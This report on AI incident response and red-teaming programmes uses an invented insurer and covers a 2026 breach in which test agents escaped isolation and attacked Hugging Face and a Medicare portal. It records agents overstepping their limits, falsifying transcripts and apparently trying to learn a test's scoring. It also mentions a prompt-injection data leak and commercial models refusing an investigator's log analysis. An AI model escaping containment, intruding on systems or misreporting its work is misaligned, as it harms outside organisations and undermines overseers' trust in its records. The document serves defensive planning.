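At 14:00 Irish time on a Tuesday, an alert shows that one of the assistant's replies contains two customers' claim numbers. By 14:20 an analyst has matched part of the reply to a stranger's injury claim and switched off the assistant's claims lookup tool. At 19:00 the team finds that somebody used prompt injection to obtain other customers' records. The lawyer classifies the incident as major under DORA because it involves malicious access to a system that supports claims handling.

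| Deadline | Notice | How the insurer counts it |
|---|---|---|
| Tuesday, 23:00 | First DORA notice to the Central Bank of Ireland | Four hours after classification |
| Wednesday, 14:00 | Notice to the model vendor | 24 hours under the contract |
| Wednesday, 14:00 | Cyber Resilience Act warning, if the insurer counts as the app's manufacturer and the flaw is part of the product | 24 hours after the alert |
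| Friday, 14:00 | GDPR notice to Ireland's Data Protection Commission | 72 hours after the alert |
| Friday, 14:00 (09:00 in New York) | Notice to New York's Department of Financial Services | 72 hours after the alert |
| Friday, 14:00 | Fuller Cyber Resilience Act notice, if that act applies | 72 hours after the alert |
| Friday, 22:30 | DORA update | 72 hours after the first notice, which the insurer sent at 22:30 on Tuesday |
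| The following Wednesday | SEC filing, if directors decide on Thursday that the leak is material | Four business days after the decision |
| Day 30, a Thursday | Notice to the affected New York residents and state agencies | 30 days after discovery |
| A month after the DORA update | Final DORA report | From the day the insurer sent the update |

The GDPR also requires the insurer to tell the affected Irish customers without undue delay, because a leak of medical details puts them at high risk. By Thursday the insurer has learned from the logs that the attacker saw the records of 340 people, 260 of them in Ireland and 80 in New York. The insurer writes to all of them on Friday. New York law would allow another four weeks to notify the 80 customers there, but they face the same risk as the Irish customers.

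The directors conclude on Thursday that the leak is not material to investors and record their reasons. A leak affecting 340 people is small for a listed company, but the directors would have to reconsider if it turned out to be much larger or led many customers to leave. The lawyer also records why the insurer is not reporting under the other rules. Insurance is not on NIS2's list of sectors, CIRCIA's final rule is not in effect, the assistant is not a high-risk system, and the insurer doesn't develop advanced models.

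The insurer has confirmed only one affected person when it sends the first DORA notice on Tuesday night, so it reports "at least one, total unknown" and corrects the figure on Friday. Both DORA and the GDPR allow companies to supply information in stages. The insurer bases every notice on the same fact sheet, which gives the time of each update so the regulators can see why the numbers changed. The fact sheet also explains prompt injection in two plain sentences, because Bruder and colleagues warn that regulators may have little experience of applying their laws to AI incidents.

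Without complete logs, the insurer would have had to estimate how many people were affected. Suppose it knew the attacker had made 2,000 attempts, each aimed at a different customer, and the same attack succeeded in 6 of 40 attempts on a sealed copy. The best estimate would be 300 people, but the 95% range would be roughly 140 to 580 because the test was so small. The GDPR allows an approximate number in the report to the regulator. But the insurer couldn't tell from an estimate whose records the attacker saw, so it would have to consider warning all 2,000 customers.

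## Rehearsing the playbooks, and what the incidents of 2026 showed

A company can rehearse its playbooks through tabletop exercises and live drills. In a tabletop exercise, the responders talk through an invented incident under time pressure, which shows whether they know what to decide and who may decide it. In a live drill, they carry out some of the steps, such as revoking a key or restoring an agent's memory, to see how long the work takes.

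CISA held two tabletop exercises on AI incidents in 2024 and drew on them for its *AI Cybersecurity Collaboration Playbook* of January 2025. The playbook mainly covers how companies and government agencies voluntarily share information about AI incidents, so it is little help in deciding who at an insurer may switch off an agent. It also predates the 2026 incidents in which AI agents broke into other organisations' systems.

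SANS, a security training company, wrote nine questions for security teams based on one of those incidents, the July breach of Hugging Face. Most have answers measured in minutes or hours. For example, SANS asks whether anyone would get a call within the hour if a slow attack began at 2 a.m. on a Saturday, and how long it would take to replace every password and key. It also asks whether the response plan covers a breach caused by a vendor's internal test, and whether the team has rehearsed two serious incidents in the same week. SANS sells accompanying courses, but a company can use the questions without them.

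### A tabletop exercise

The invented insurer runs a two-hour tabletop exercise twice a year. The players are the analyst on call, the owner of the affected agent, the heads of security and technology, the lawyer, the press officer and the chief operating officer. The test lead runs the exercise and a colleague keeps time. In one exercise each year, deputies take their managers' places, because a real incident may happen while the managers are on holiday.

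The test lead tells the players only what they would know at that point in a real incident. The lead gives them each new fact at a fixed time, even if they haven't dealt with the previous one, and each fact must require a decision. When a player says that security would replace the key, the test lead asks who would do it and whether that person has access at the weekend.

This exercise concerns the renewals agent.

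| Minute | Time in the story | New fact | Decision it forces |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Saturday, 02:10 | Three medium alerts in an hour show that the agent has cancelled 12 policies; it normally cancels them only in office hours | Whether to wake anyone |
| 10 | 02:40 | The total is 45 and rising, and nobody knows why | The incident level and the first restriction |
| 30 | 04:00 | The model that summarises logs refuses to process them because they contain attack text | How to continue the investigation |
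| 50 | 06:30 | The analyst's four-hour authority is about to run out, and the agent's owner isn't answering the phone | Who can extend the restriction |
| 65 | 09:00 | The disclosure inbox contains a message from Thursday night: a software supplier's test agent has used one of the insurer's keys | Whether this is the same incident, whom to call and what to ask for |
| 85 | 11:00 | The customer assistant shows a customer someone else's claim, and the supplier plans to publish its own account at noon | Who leads the second incident, and what to tell customers |

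The insurer's rules are clear about how to respond to the second fact. With 45 customers affected, the incident is at level 3, and the team raises it to level 4 because the harm is growing and nobody knows the cause. The team then has 15 minutes to impose a restriction, and the analyst can remove the cancellation tool without asking anyone. But removing the tool doesn't restore cover for the 45 customers who have already lost it, and the test lead waits to see who notices.

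The timekeeper measures how long each decision takes after the fact that calls for it.

| Decision | Target | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Wake someone | 5 minutes | 12 minutes |
| Set the level and name a restriction | 5 minutes | 4 minutes |
| Reinstate the cancelled policies | 15 minutes | 41 minutes |
| Choose another way to read the logs | 10 minutes | No decision |
| Name someone who can extend the restriction | 5 minutes | 3 minutes |
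| Phone the supplier | 5 minutes | 9 minutes |
| Appoint a leader for the second incident | 5 minutes | 14 minutes |

The players did not decide to wake anyone until the second fact arrived. A real analyst might take even longer because, unlike the players, they would not know an incident was coming.

Within five working days the test lead writes two pages that list each late or missing decision, its cause, the change to make, an owner and a date. The analyst, for example, had no rule for several medium alerts on one system, so the head of security writes one. Six weeks later, the team repeats only the parts that went badly, which takes about 20 minutes. Overdue changes go to the quarterly review meeting with the other late fixes. Each exercise takes about five person-days, including two for preparation.

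### Live drills

In a tabletop exercise, a player can say a key has been replaced without actually replacing it. The insurer therefore also runs a short drill every quarter, in which staff carry out one step and the timekeeper records how long it takes.

In the first drill, a marked alert goes out at 2 a.m. on a Saturday. Only the head of security knows the date. The analyst doesn't see the alert for 50 minutes because it went to a chat channel instead of a phone. In the second drill, engineers replace the claims agent's key. They had estimated that this would take half an hour, but it takes more than five hours because a nightly payments job that nobody had listed uses the same key. In other drills, staff restore an agent's notes from a backup and call the vendor's security contact out of hours.

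A drill can cause a real incident, so the engineers practise on the test copy before they change anything live. Every message carries the word "exercise", and one named person can stop the drill. The insurer warns its bank and vendor beforehand, doesn't send practice notices to regulators, and cancels the drill if a real incident is open.

### The breach of Hugging Face from both sides

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack, in an environment meant to isolate them from the internet and from one another. The isolation failed, as it did in the misconfigured evaluations at other organisations, and agents broke into Hugging Face. In METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), researchers from two non-profits found that about 1,200 agents had been exchanging messages and that about 700 of them joined the attack.

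Neither company knew at first that they were dealing with the same event.

| Date | Hugging Face | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| 27 June | | An alert leads staff to the agents' activity; they let the test continue |
| 5–7 July | | Staff find that agents have taken over an internal server, rebuild it and resume the tests |
| 11–13 July | Agents are inside its production systems until staff cut network access | Unaware of the attack |
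| 16 July | Publishes a first account, with the attacker unknown | |
| 17 July | | Asks Hugging Face, as a customer, whether its own data is safe |
| 19 July | | A new alert leads staff to stop the tests |
| 20 July | Confirms that credentials found by OpenAI match its case | Tells Hugging Face that its agents were probably responsible |
| 21 July | | Publishes its first account |
| 27 July | Publishes a detailed timeline | |
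| 26 August | | Publishes a technical report, on the same day as METR's |

METR's researchers did not examine how OpenAI investigated or repaired the problem, because that was outside their agreed scope. The facts about OpenAI's response come from OpenAI itself.

Hugging Face's security tools produced alerts during the attack. The company lacked a way to connect them and raise their priority, according to *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*, a summary by the consultancy noze. SANS adds that the alerts came in over a weekend at the wrong severity, and that nobody on call was paged. About 58 hours passed between the first confirmed access to a production system and the last recorded action, according to the two companies' timelines.

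The missing step was a rule for escalating several weak signals together. Hugging Face says in its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) that it has since improved its alerting so that a serious signal reaches a responder within minutes on any day.

Hugging Face, quoted in Constellation Research's *Hugging Face OpenAI attack postmortem points to lack of AI agent visibility*, explains that thousands of failed attempts hid the successful one, so it would be unfair to conclude that the staff ignored obvious warnings. A lower alert threshold might have caught the attack, but it might also have woken someone on many harmless nights. The insurer can check this for its own systems by running the new rule on the past three months of alerts and counting how often it would have called someone.

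To investigate the incident, Hugging Face had to analyse more than 17,000 recorded events. It first tried leading commercial models, which refused because their safeguards couldn't distinguish an investigator from an attacker. It then ran an open-weight model, GLM-5.2, on its own machines and finished the analysis in hours rather than the days it says such work usually takes.

The improvised fallback worked, but the affected company had not chosen and tested one beforehand. SANS reports that the company had not yet checked the model for hidden behaviour. SANS recommends that small teams rent capacity under an arrangement approved in advance instead of buying hardware. The insurer now tests its log-summarising model every quarter on a sample of old attack text, and keeps a second model ready in case the first refuses.

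The records could also mislead investigators. A separate SANS article describes logs full of agents' monologues and test code that looked like malicious software. METR found that agents had falsified parts of about 7% of the transcripts it evaluated, although only on a small scale. An agent's own transcript is therefore weak evidence of what it did. The insurer's responders compare it with the payment system's log, which the agent can't edit.

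**Attribution.** OpenAI and Hugging Face were in contact on 17 July but did not realise until 20 July that their incidents were linked. They found the link because OpenAI had preserved files that the agents had stored with an outside service. The files contained Hugging Face credentials, two of which Hugging Face had already replaced during its own response. Preserving evidence before cleaning up worked, as did asking the other company directly.

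The agents' motive is less certain. Hugging Face's timeline, quoted in Schneier on Security's *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (2026), describes an attempt to steal the test's solutions. METR concluded that the agents mainly wanted to learn how the test's scoring program worked. An incident report should keep what the agents did separate from why they did it, because the explanation may change.

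Hugging Face's team contained the incident by cutting network access, replacing credentials and rebuilding the compromised machines. Cloud Security Alliance's *Hugging Face Incident Initial Post-Mortem* (2026), which security chiefs reviewed, lists mass replacement of credentials among the steps that worked. This was safer than replacing only the credentials that seemed stolen, because a simple search of the logs found just a quarter of the stolen secrets, according to noze.

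**Containment at OpenAI.** OpenAI's staff had three chances to stop the tests. By 27 June they had linked the activity to a test in which agents were using an internal server to exchange messages and reach other parts of the network, but the staff on call advised that there was no need to stop it. OpenAI had no written stop condition, such as the one in the insurer's playbook for agents, which requires staff to switch off an agent if it reaches a system outside its task.

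This decision may have been more reasonable than it looks in hindsight. The agents' job was to hack things, so activity that looked like an attack was normal. Stopping the test might not have prevented the breach either, because the agents later got out through a different, previously unknown flaw. But a stop condition is useful in situations like this because it doesn't depend on a tired responder correctly guessing what an alert means.

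On 5 July the response was much stronger. Staff took the compromised server offline, preserved its storage and revoked the agents' credentials. They then blocked the known routes and resumed testing on 7 July. Within about a day, agents had reached the internet by another route. The recovery test fell short, because it should include attempts to get out by any route as well as the one just closed. Even a good test might have missed an unknown flaw, so keeping the resumed testing disconnected from anything that could reach the internet would have been safer.

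The alert on 19 July came at 12:03 UTC, and staff began stopping the tests at 17:37. In those five and a half hours, agents read 956 secrets from OpenAI's own systems. The insurer allows 15 minutes to impose a restriction in its most serious incidents, but that time is counted from when someone sets the severity level, and OpenAI's responders first had to work out what the alert meant. On 29 July, OpenAI found and shut down one more version from the same model family, six days after reporting that it had shut down the rest. A complete list of running versions would have helped OpenAI find it sooner.

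Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes the earlier alerts as signs OpenAI missed. OpenAI accepts that some could have led to an earlier response. Its changes are sensible, but it was still developing them when it published its report. They define which behaviours staff must escalate, and who may pause a test, notify outsiders or approve a restart.

Publishing partial facts and correcting them openly worked for both Hugging Face and OpenAI. Hugging Face published its first account three days after the attack ended, before it knew who was responsible or whether customers' data was affected. It told users to replace their access tokens as a precaution. According to the later timeline, the only customer content the agents had reached was five datasets apparently connected to hacking tests. OpenAI (2026) published the day after the two companies made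 the connection, and added dated updates to the same page.

### The Medicare portal

OpenAI was much slower to report an earlier incident in Australia. An agent researching public medical spending for an internal test broke into a statistics portal for Medicare, the public health insurance programme. It read some non-public files, but OpenAI says it read no patient records. Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal* quotes Deputy Prime Minister Richard Marles calling the impact "relatively minor".

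Documents released to parliament in November give the times, as reported in Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach*.

| Date (Australian Eastern Standard Time) | Event | Days since the breach |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent breaks into the portal | 0 |
| By 12 August | OpenAI's security team has recorded the incident | 54 |
| 10 September, 02:42 | OpenAI emails Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare | 83 |
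| 11 September, 14:12 | The agency's security team sees the email | 84 |
| 14 September | Staff begin checking whether the vulnerability is real | 87 |

The prime minister's office and the national cyber security bodies learned of the breach nine days after the email. The prime minister, Anthony Albanese, announced it on 24 September, according to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026).

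The first 54 days are the hardest to judge. OpenAI found the incident by reviewing billions of past agent runs, a search it began after the Hugging Face breach. A monitor that blocked the agent's action in June would have been better, but a harmful run is easier to recognise when investigators already know what to look for.

The 29 days OpenAI took to email the victim after recording the incident are much harder to defend. ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took 'way too long'* reports that OpenAI attributed the delay to "validating and investigating the facts". At a parliamentary hearing in October, the company's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, said its response "was not good enough". Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* also reports his view that it is better to notify with partial information. OpenAI had done that with Hugging Face,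 although Hugging Face already knew about the attack and was looking for the cause.

Services Australia's response had gaps too. Its systems hadn't detected the breach, and Kwon agreed that it might never have been discovered without OpenAI's email. OpenAI sent the email to an inbox for tip-offs from the public and described a "security vulnerability", although the text made clear that a model had already read files on the server. Staff handled the email like an ordinary vulnerability report, and it waited until after the weekend.

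The insurer would probably have done the same. Its disclosure policy allows three working days to acknowledge a report, which is reasonable for a flaw nobody has used but too slow for a breach. The insurer therefore adds a question to its disclosure form asking whether anyone has already gained access. If the answer is yes, the system pages the analyst on call. Emails don't go through the form, so someone also reads the disclosure inbox every day, including weekends. These checks matter more now that AI companies are reviewing their old tests. OpenAI has told more than 100 organisations about incidents involving its agents.

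The insurer also finds a gap in its playbook for agents that exceed their authority. The playbook covers harm to the insurer and its customers but not to outsiders, even though the claims agent exchanges messages with hundreds of garages. The new version gives the system owner 24 hours to contact anyone whose system the agent has entered, by phone if possible, and share whatever the team knows by then.

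### How long do companies take to disclose?

The security company Manifold has listed 59 publicly reported incidents between July 2025 and September 2026 in which agents took harmful actions that their operators didn't intend. IT Brew's *What does good rogue agent disclosure etiquette look like?* gives the results as of 30 October 2026. The median time from the agent's first action to disclosure was 70 days. Companies fully disclosed the root cause in 24% of cases (about 14) and the exact model and version in 12% (about seven).

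Manifold specialises in AI security, so it benefits if companies worry about rogue agents. It also decided what counted as full disclosure. The larger problem is that the list contains only incidents that became public, and companies may never disclose some others. An incident from September could be on the list only if it was disclosed within two months, which pulls the median down. Reviews that uncover old incidents, like OpenAI's, push it up. The 70-day median therefore describes these 59 cases and is a poor estimate for agent incidents in general.

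The median also combines delays with different remedies. By the same measure, Hugging Face published its first account seven days after the first recorded action, while the Medicare breach took 97 days to become public. Of those 97 days, 54 passed before OpenAI recorded the incident, another 29 before it told the agency, and another 14 before the government told the public. Better monitoring could shorten the first period, but shortening the second would require OpenAI to decide to tell the agency sooner.

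The findings on missing details are useful even if the sample is unrepresentative. A reader who doesn't know the model version can't tell whether their own system has the same weakness. A company may have good reason to withhold a root cause, for instance if other companies haven't yet fixed the same flaw. The insurer's template for public incident reports has separate fields for the first action, detection, containment, notice to those affected, model version and cause. If the insurer leaves a field empty, it must say why and when it expects to fill it in.

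## Telling a working programme from one kept for show

A programme is for show if its activity would look the same even if it never changed a decision. A company can test every quarter, hold its drills on time and publish incident reports without changing how it runs its AI systems. Usually nobody plans this. If managers judge the test lead by evaluations finished and the engineers by tickets closed, they can all do well while the same weaknesses remain.

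To tell whether a programme works, an outsider such as a regulator, a corporate customer or a new board member has to look for decisions that changed because of a test, a report or a drill. Counting these activities can't reveal whether the programme is kept for show.

### Signs that an outsider can check

| Ask to see | Working programme | Programme for show |
|---|---|---|
| The last release that a finding delayed or restricted | A dated decision and the finding behind it | No example, ever |
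| Today's attack set and last year's | New attacks, with the reason for each | The same list every quarter |
| Proof that a flaw is closed | A retest with the version and number of attempts | A ticket marked "closed" |
| What the tests covered | Systems tested out of the full inventory, with the gaps listed | The number of tests |
| What the board received | Bad results, and the board's response in the minutes | Summaries that call for no response |
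| Proof that staff can contain an incident | Times from drills, including slow ones | A signed playbook |

The first sign is the most telling, but it takes time to appear. The invented insurer runs about 20 triggered retests a year. Even if one change in 20 introduced a flaw serious enough to delay a release, and the testers caught every one, the insurer would have a 36% chance of going a year without a delay. Over three years, the chance falls to about 5%. A company that has delayed no releases in three years of frequent changes either makes unusually safe changes or ignores its tests.

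The outsider should choose which cases to examine, because almost any company can produce one well-documented repair. For the insurer's poisoned price list in March, for example, an outsider can check in the payment system's log that the claims agent did not resume approving payments on its own until it had passed the retest.

Even a small random sample of findings can reveal that a company closes some without a retest. If it closed a fifth of its findings this way, a sample of three would include at least one of them about half the time, and a sample of ten about nine times in ten.

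### Measures worth reporting

Four measures cover most of what a board needs to follow from one quarter to the next.

| Measure | Formula | How to game it | Cross-check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage | Systems tested on schedule ÷ all systems in the inventory | Leave systems off the inventory; count a quick scan as a test | Purchasing records; hours spent on each system |
| Time to fix | Date of the passed retest − date of the first report | Start the clock late; leave out open findings | Date of the original message or transcript |
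| Recurrence | Repaired flaws that work again ÷ repaired flaws retested | Stop trying variants; record a returning flaw as a new one | Comparison of new findings with old ones |
| Outsiders' share | Flaws first found by outsiders ÷ all confirmed flaws | Hide the reporting form; pad the total with trivial findings | Number of reports received; the share among serious flaws only |

**Coverage.** The insurer believed it had nine AI systems when it had 14. If it had tested all nine, it would have reported 100% coverage when the true figure was 64%. It could also test its six low-tier systems in six person-days and report 43% coverage without examining any agent that can move money, so it reports each tier separately.

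**Time to fix.** The insurer reports the median and the 90th percentile, the times within which it fixed half and nine in ten of its findings. Suppose ten repairs took 3, 5, 6, 8, 9, 11, 14, 20, 45 and 120 days. The median is 10 days and the 90th percentile is 45. If two more findings have been open for 150 and 200 days, including them raises the median only to 12.5 days, but raises the 90th percentile to at least 150. A company that counts only closed findings can therefore improve its figures by leaving the hard ones open.

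**Recurrence** is the share of repaired flaws that work again when testers retry them. If 3 of 25 do, recurrence is 12%. A low figure is reassuring only if the testers tried hard. Most repairs to a model lower an attack's success rate without removing the flaw, so a company that reports no recurrence for two years may be retrying each attack only in its original wording.

**The outsiders' share** is the percentage of flaws that people outside the company found first. If outsiders were first to find 5 of 40 flaws, the share is 12.5%. Incidents count as outside discoveries too, since an attacker found the flaw before the testers did. This measure is the hardest to interpret. It could fall because the company's own testers have improved, or because researchers have stopped using a reporting address that nobody answers.

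With a few dozen findings a year, all of these figures vary considerably by chance, so they need uncertainty ranges, as success rates do.

### Estimating what the testers missed

The measures above cover only flaws that somebody has found. If two teams test the same system separately, the overlap between their results gives a rough estimate of how many flaws both teams missed. Biologists use the same method to estimate how many fish are in a lake.

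Suppose one team finds 20 flaws in the claims agent, another finds 15, and 6 are the same. The second team found 6 of the first team's 20, or 30%. If it also found 30% of all the flaws in the agent, then its 15 findings are 30% of the total, which must be about 50:

estimated total = first team's flaws × second team's flaws ÷ flaws in common = 20 × 15 ÷ 6 = 50

Together the teams found 20 + 15 − 6 = 29 different flaws, so about 21 of the estimated 50 remain undiscovered. The estimate is imprecise because the teams found only six flaws in common. One common method gives a 95% range of roughly 35 to 80 flaws in total.

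The calculation assumes that:

- both teams test the same version with the same scope;
- neither knows what the other has found;
- every flaw is about equally easy to find;
- somebody can tell reliably when two findings are the same flaw.

The third assumption is nearly always false, so the estimate is too low. The agent might have 110 flaws, of which 10 are easy to find and 100 are hard. Each team finds seven of the easy ones, while the first team finds 13 of the hard ones and the second finds eight. The teams would again have 20 and 15 findings, with about six in common, and the formula would again give a total of 50. That total implies that about 21 flaws remain to be found, when the true number is about 81.

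The estimate can also be too high. This happens if one team concentrates on email and the other on uploaded documents, because they will share few findings. It also happens if the teams describe a flaw they both found in different words and nobody notices.

A company can get a flattering estimate by letting the second team read the first team's notes. If the teams then have 12 flaws in common, the estimated total falls to 25, of which they have found 23. An outsider should therefore ask how the company kept the teams apart before looking at the number. The insurer makes the estimate once a year, when its own testers and the outside team both evaluate the claims agent in the same three weeks, which adds 15 person-days to the plan. The result is most useful as a warning. Many missing flaws are a good reason to reduce what the agent can do, but the company shouldn't take much reassurance from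 a low estimate.

### Two board reports

The insurer and an invented rival each report running 28 evaluations, recording 40 flaws, and holding two tabletop exercises and four drills in one year.

| Subject | The rival's report | The insurer's report |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage | We completed all 28 planned evaluations | We tested all 14 systems, but the spring test of the claims agent left out email, which an attacker used in August |
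| Flaws | We closed all 40 | 33 passed a retest, 5 are under restriction, and the head of claims and head of security accepted 2 until June |
| Speed | We dealt promptly with every serious issue | Median 24 days, 90th percentile 80 days |
| Outside reports | We have a disclosure policy | Outsiders were first to find 5 of the 40, including two leaks of customers' records |
| Drills | We completed all four | Replacing one key took over five hours; we had expected half an hour |
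| For the board | Please note this report | Choose between quarterly tests of the renewals agent and a rule that staff approve its changes, which would save 48 person-days a year |

Every line of the rival's report could be true, but it doesn't give a director enough information to ask about a missing route of attack or a slow drill, and it leaves them no decision to make. The rival's testers may be doing excellent work that the report leaves out, so an outsider should ask for the records behind it before judging the programme.

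The insurer's report makes the company look worse than its rival. If the board responds by blaming the test lead, next year's report will probably resemble the rival's. *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (Feffer, Sinha and colleagues, 2024) cites an older warning from the security field that treating red teaming as an audit may yield less information about vulnerabilities. For the same reason, the insurer doesn't tie anyone's bonus to the number of findings.

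### Maturity models

A maturity model is a scale on which a company rates its own practices, usually from improvised to well established. The security vendor Cycode's *5 AI Security Maturity Models Compared (2026)* lists five for AI that appeared between August 2025 and June 2026. OWASP published two of them. The others come from SANS, the Cloud Security Alliance, and the consultancy Accenture working with Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute.

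OWASP's first model, the AI Maturity Assessment, has three levels in areas such as governance, verification and operations. Tripwire's *Understanding OWASP AI Maturity Assessment* explains that a company can apply it through a short questionnaire or a detailed audit of evidence. An outsider needs to know which method the company used, because a top level on the questionnaire is only a self-assessment.

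The Cloud Security Alliance's AI Security Maturity Model has five levels and twelve categories. *Introducing the AI Security Maturity Model* describes a companion document that lists the evidence for every objective, so an outsider can request specific evidence. OWASP's second model covers agents. One of its leaders, Ariel Fogel of Pillar Security, says in Infosecurity Magazine's *Infosecurity Europe* (2026) that most organisations deploy agents faster than they can govern them.

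These models help find neglected areas, such as a missing reporting channel at a company with good tests. They are too new for anyone to know whether a higher level leads to fewer AI incidents. The nearest evidence concerns cyber security in general. The security consultancy Kroll found AI-related security incidents at 89% of organisations with very low cyber maturity and 54% of those with very high maturity. Kroll sells security services, and the two groups may differ in size or in how they use AI, so the gap doesn't prove that maturity prevents incidents. The gap may also understate the benefit, since mature companies are better at noticing incidents.

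### What an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate shows

A certificate has the advantage that someone outside the company has examined the management system. The first stage of the audit takes a day or two and covers the system's design, including its policies and documents, according to Cloud Security Alliance's *ISO 42001 Lessons Learned from Auditing and Implementing the Framework*. In the second stage, which typically takes one to three weeks, auditors interview staff, watch processes and collect evidence that the system works as described. The certificate then lasts three years, subject to follow-up audits, according to Cloud Security Alliance's *What to Expect in the ISO 42001 Certification Process*. ISO (2025) published ISO/IEC 42006, which sets requirements for the competence and consistency of the bodies that audit companies against ISO 42001.

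A certificate is reasonable evidence that a company assigns responsibilities, holds its reviews and keeps records, and it is much stronger evidence of this than a signed policy.

An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate is little evidence that a particular system resists attack. AIQI's *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ) about ISO/IEC 42001* notes that such standards focus on an organisation's practices, whereas the EU's AI Act deals with individual AI systems. The audit covers a whole management system in one to three weeks, and it doesn't replace the 15 person-days that the insurer's testers spend on the claims agent alone.

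If a certificate's scope is the department that builds a company's chatbot, the certificate is no evidence about an agent that the claims department bought. An outsider should ask for the scope statement, the date of the last follow-up audit and the list of faults that the auditor found. The list of faults is the most informative, because a company that can show how it corrected one can show that the audit led to a change.

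### How many companies test their plans?

Few companies appear to have tested whether they can switch an AI system off. ISACA, a professional association for IT auditors and security staff, polled more than 3,400 people in 2026. Only 12% said their organisation had a documented process for shutting down or overriding AI systems and tested it regularly (*The AI Security Gap*). Of those polled, 39% did not know whether such a process existed, and 56% did not know how long it would take to halt a system after a security incident (*Global survey of 3,400+ digital trust professionals reveals gaps in policy*, 2026).

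These answers come from individuals, so some who didn't know may work at companies where a colleague runs the drill every month. ISACA also sells AI training and credentials. But the respondents work in audit, security and governance, and if they don't know who can stop a system, the person on call may not know either.

ISACA's *AI Pulse Poll Reveals Rampant Uncertainty on Enterprise Landscape* (2026) reports that another 32% believed they could halt a system within an hour. The share who have timed it is probably smaller. The insurer's engineers were just as confident about replacing a key until they ran the drill.

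A survey of 600 senior security decision-makers by Sygnia, a company that sells incident response, supports the same conclusion for ordinary cyber response. TechTarget's *The incident response mistake 73% of leaders make* reports that 99% of organisations had a formal plan, but 73% of the leaders said they would not be fully ready to carry it out if a major attack came the next day. Because nearly every company has a plan, an outsider can infer almost nothing about readiness from its existence. The time from the last drill is much more informative because so few companies can supply it.

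### The security theatre critique

The best-known charge that AI testing is for show came from Feffer and colleagues in January 2024. They examined six public red-teaming exercises, covering Microsoft's Bing Chat, OpenAI's GPT-4, DeepMind's Gopher, two versions of Anthropic's Claude, and a range of models at the hacker conference DEF CON. Every exercise found problematic behaviour, but none led to a decision not to release the model.

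The researchers also found that:

- testers with little time kept returning to the kinds of harm that were easiest to produce;
- only half of the exercises led to the publication of specific examples;
- developers often gave few details of their repairs, so readers couldn't tell whether they had solved the problem.

"Red-Teaming for Generative AI: Silver Bullet or Security Theater?" suggests a reason why nobody blocked a release. An internal team has a conflict of interest and may never recommend blocking one, while an external team that would recommend it usually has no power to enforce it. The paper concludes that presenting red teaming as the answer to every risk "verge[s] on security theater".

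The critique is narrower than its title suggests. In all six cases, red teaming revealed harmful behaviour that more systematic methods seemed to have missed, and Feffer and colleagues wanted companies to keep doing it alongside other tests. The sample is also small and unrepresentative, since it consists of six exercises that companies chose to make public. The tests may have had an effect even though they blocked no release. Two of the developers tested for six or seven months before release and may have fixed a lot in that time, but outsiders can't tell without published retests.

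Microsoft's *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (2025) acknowledges these doubts about red teaming and responds with a defined threat model and case studies. It also describes the aim as imitating real attacks on a complete system, rather than only checking a model's answers. This answers the complaint about vague goals better than the one about decisions. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025) argues that most efforts still focus too narrowly on technical flaws in models, despite decades of broader practice in cyber security.

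On decisions, the suspension of Claude Fable 5 in 2026 is the clearest public counterexample, because it followed from a finding by outside testers. The suspension took a government order, which fits the researchers' point that outside testers need someone with power behind them. Many experts thought the finding too minor to justify the order, so a halted release does not prove good judgement.

Feffer and colleagues end with a list of questions for anyone planning an exercise. A company that keeps its programme for show would struggle to answer several of them, such as what level of risk is acceptable, who is responsible for the repair, and how the company will check that the repair works. The answers are most convincing if the company wrote them down before the test.

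### Audit laws and voluntary checks

Illinois is the first US state to require outside audits of AI safety. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) reports that the governor signed the law on 6 July 2026 and that the audits begin in 2028. The law uses the same computing threshold as California's SB 53, and the audits apply only to developers with annual revenue above $500 million, so the law doesn't require a deployer like the insurer to have one.

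Several rules in the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* address the conflict of interest that Feffer and colleagues described. The developer and auditor cannot have a financial interest in each other, and the auditor's fee cannot depend on the result. The auditor can see unredacted documents and must assess the developer's internal controls, including whether senior staff have real authority to carry out the safety rules. The developer must publish the auditor's report, with a summary, within 30 days of receiving it, but may remove trade secrets and sensitive security details. The state's Attorney General can seek penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one.

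The main weakness is that each developer writes the safety framework that its auditor checks. The law lists the subjects a framework must cover but lets the developer set the thresholds, so a developer that promises little can comply more easily. The developer also chooses and pays the auditor, as companies do for audits of their accounts. The published reports should still help deployers. From 2028, the insurer can read what an auditor found at its model vendor instead of relying on the vendor's own description.

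A California law requires the state to set up a public register of AI auditors by 1 January 2029, according to CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026). From that date, only registered auditors may sell or conduct the audits the law covers. They may not seek a job with a company while auditing it, or take on an audit if a business or financial tie would compromise their independence. The public can report misconduct, and the state can remove an auditor from the register. These rules make a biased audit riskier for the auditor, but they are less help in judging whether the auditor knows how to attack an agent.

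A second California law creates a voluntary framework for independent organisations that assess AI systems. These organisations will need independence, appropriate expertise and credible methods, according to Sen. Jerry McNerney's office (*Newsom Signs McNerney’s Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*). The White House accord that six technology companies signed on 29 September 2026 is also voluntary. It covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, according to the Associated Press (*Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development*, 2026). A signatory that skipped its audit would break its promise but face no penalty under the accord.

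None of these measures gives an outsider an independent view of a deployer. Except where regulators test financial companies, pressure on deployers has to come from customers and business partners, who can ask for the evidence before signing a contract.

### Can a small company afford this?

The insurer's testing alone takes 276 person-days a year, which a small firm could not manage. But a small firm usually has fewer systems, and those systems can do less. An invented example is an insurance broker with 30 staff, an assistant on its website and an office tool that summarises email.

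| Work | Person-days a year |
|---|---|
| Update the inventory every quarter | 1 |
| Test the website assistant twice | 6 |
| Make four short retests after changes | 2 |
| Read and answer outside reports | 2 |
| Time two shutdown drills | 1 |
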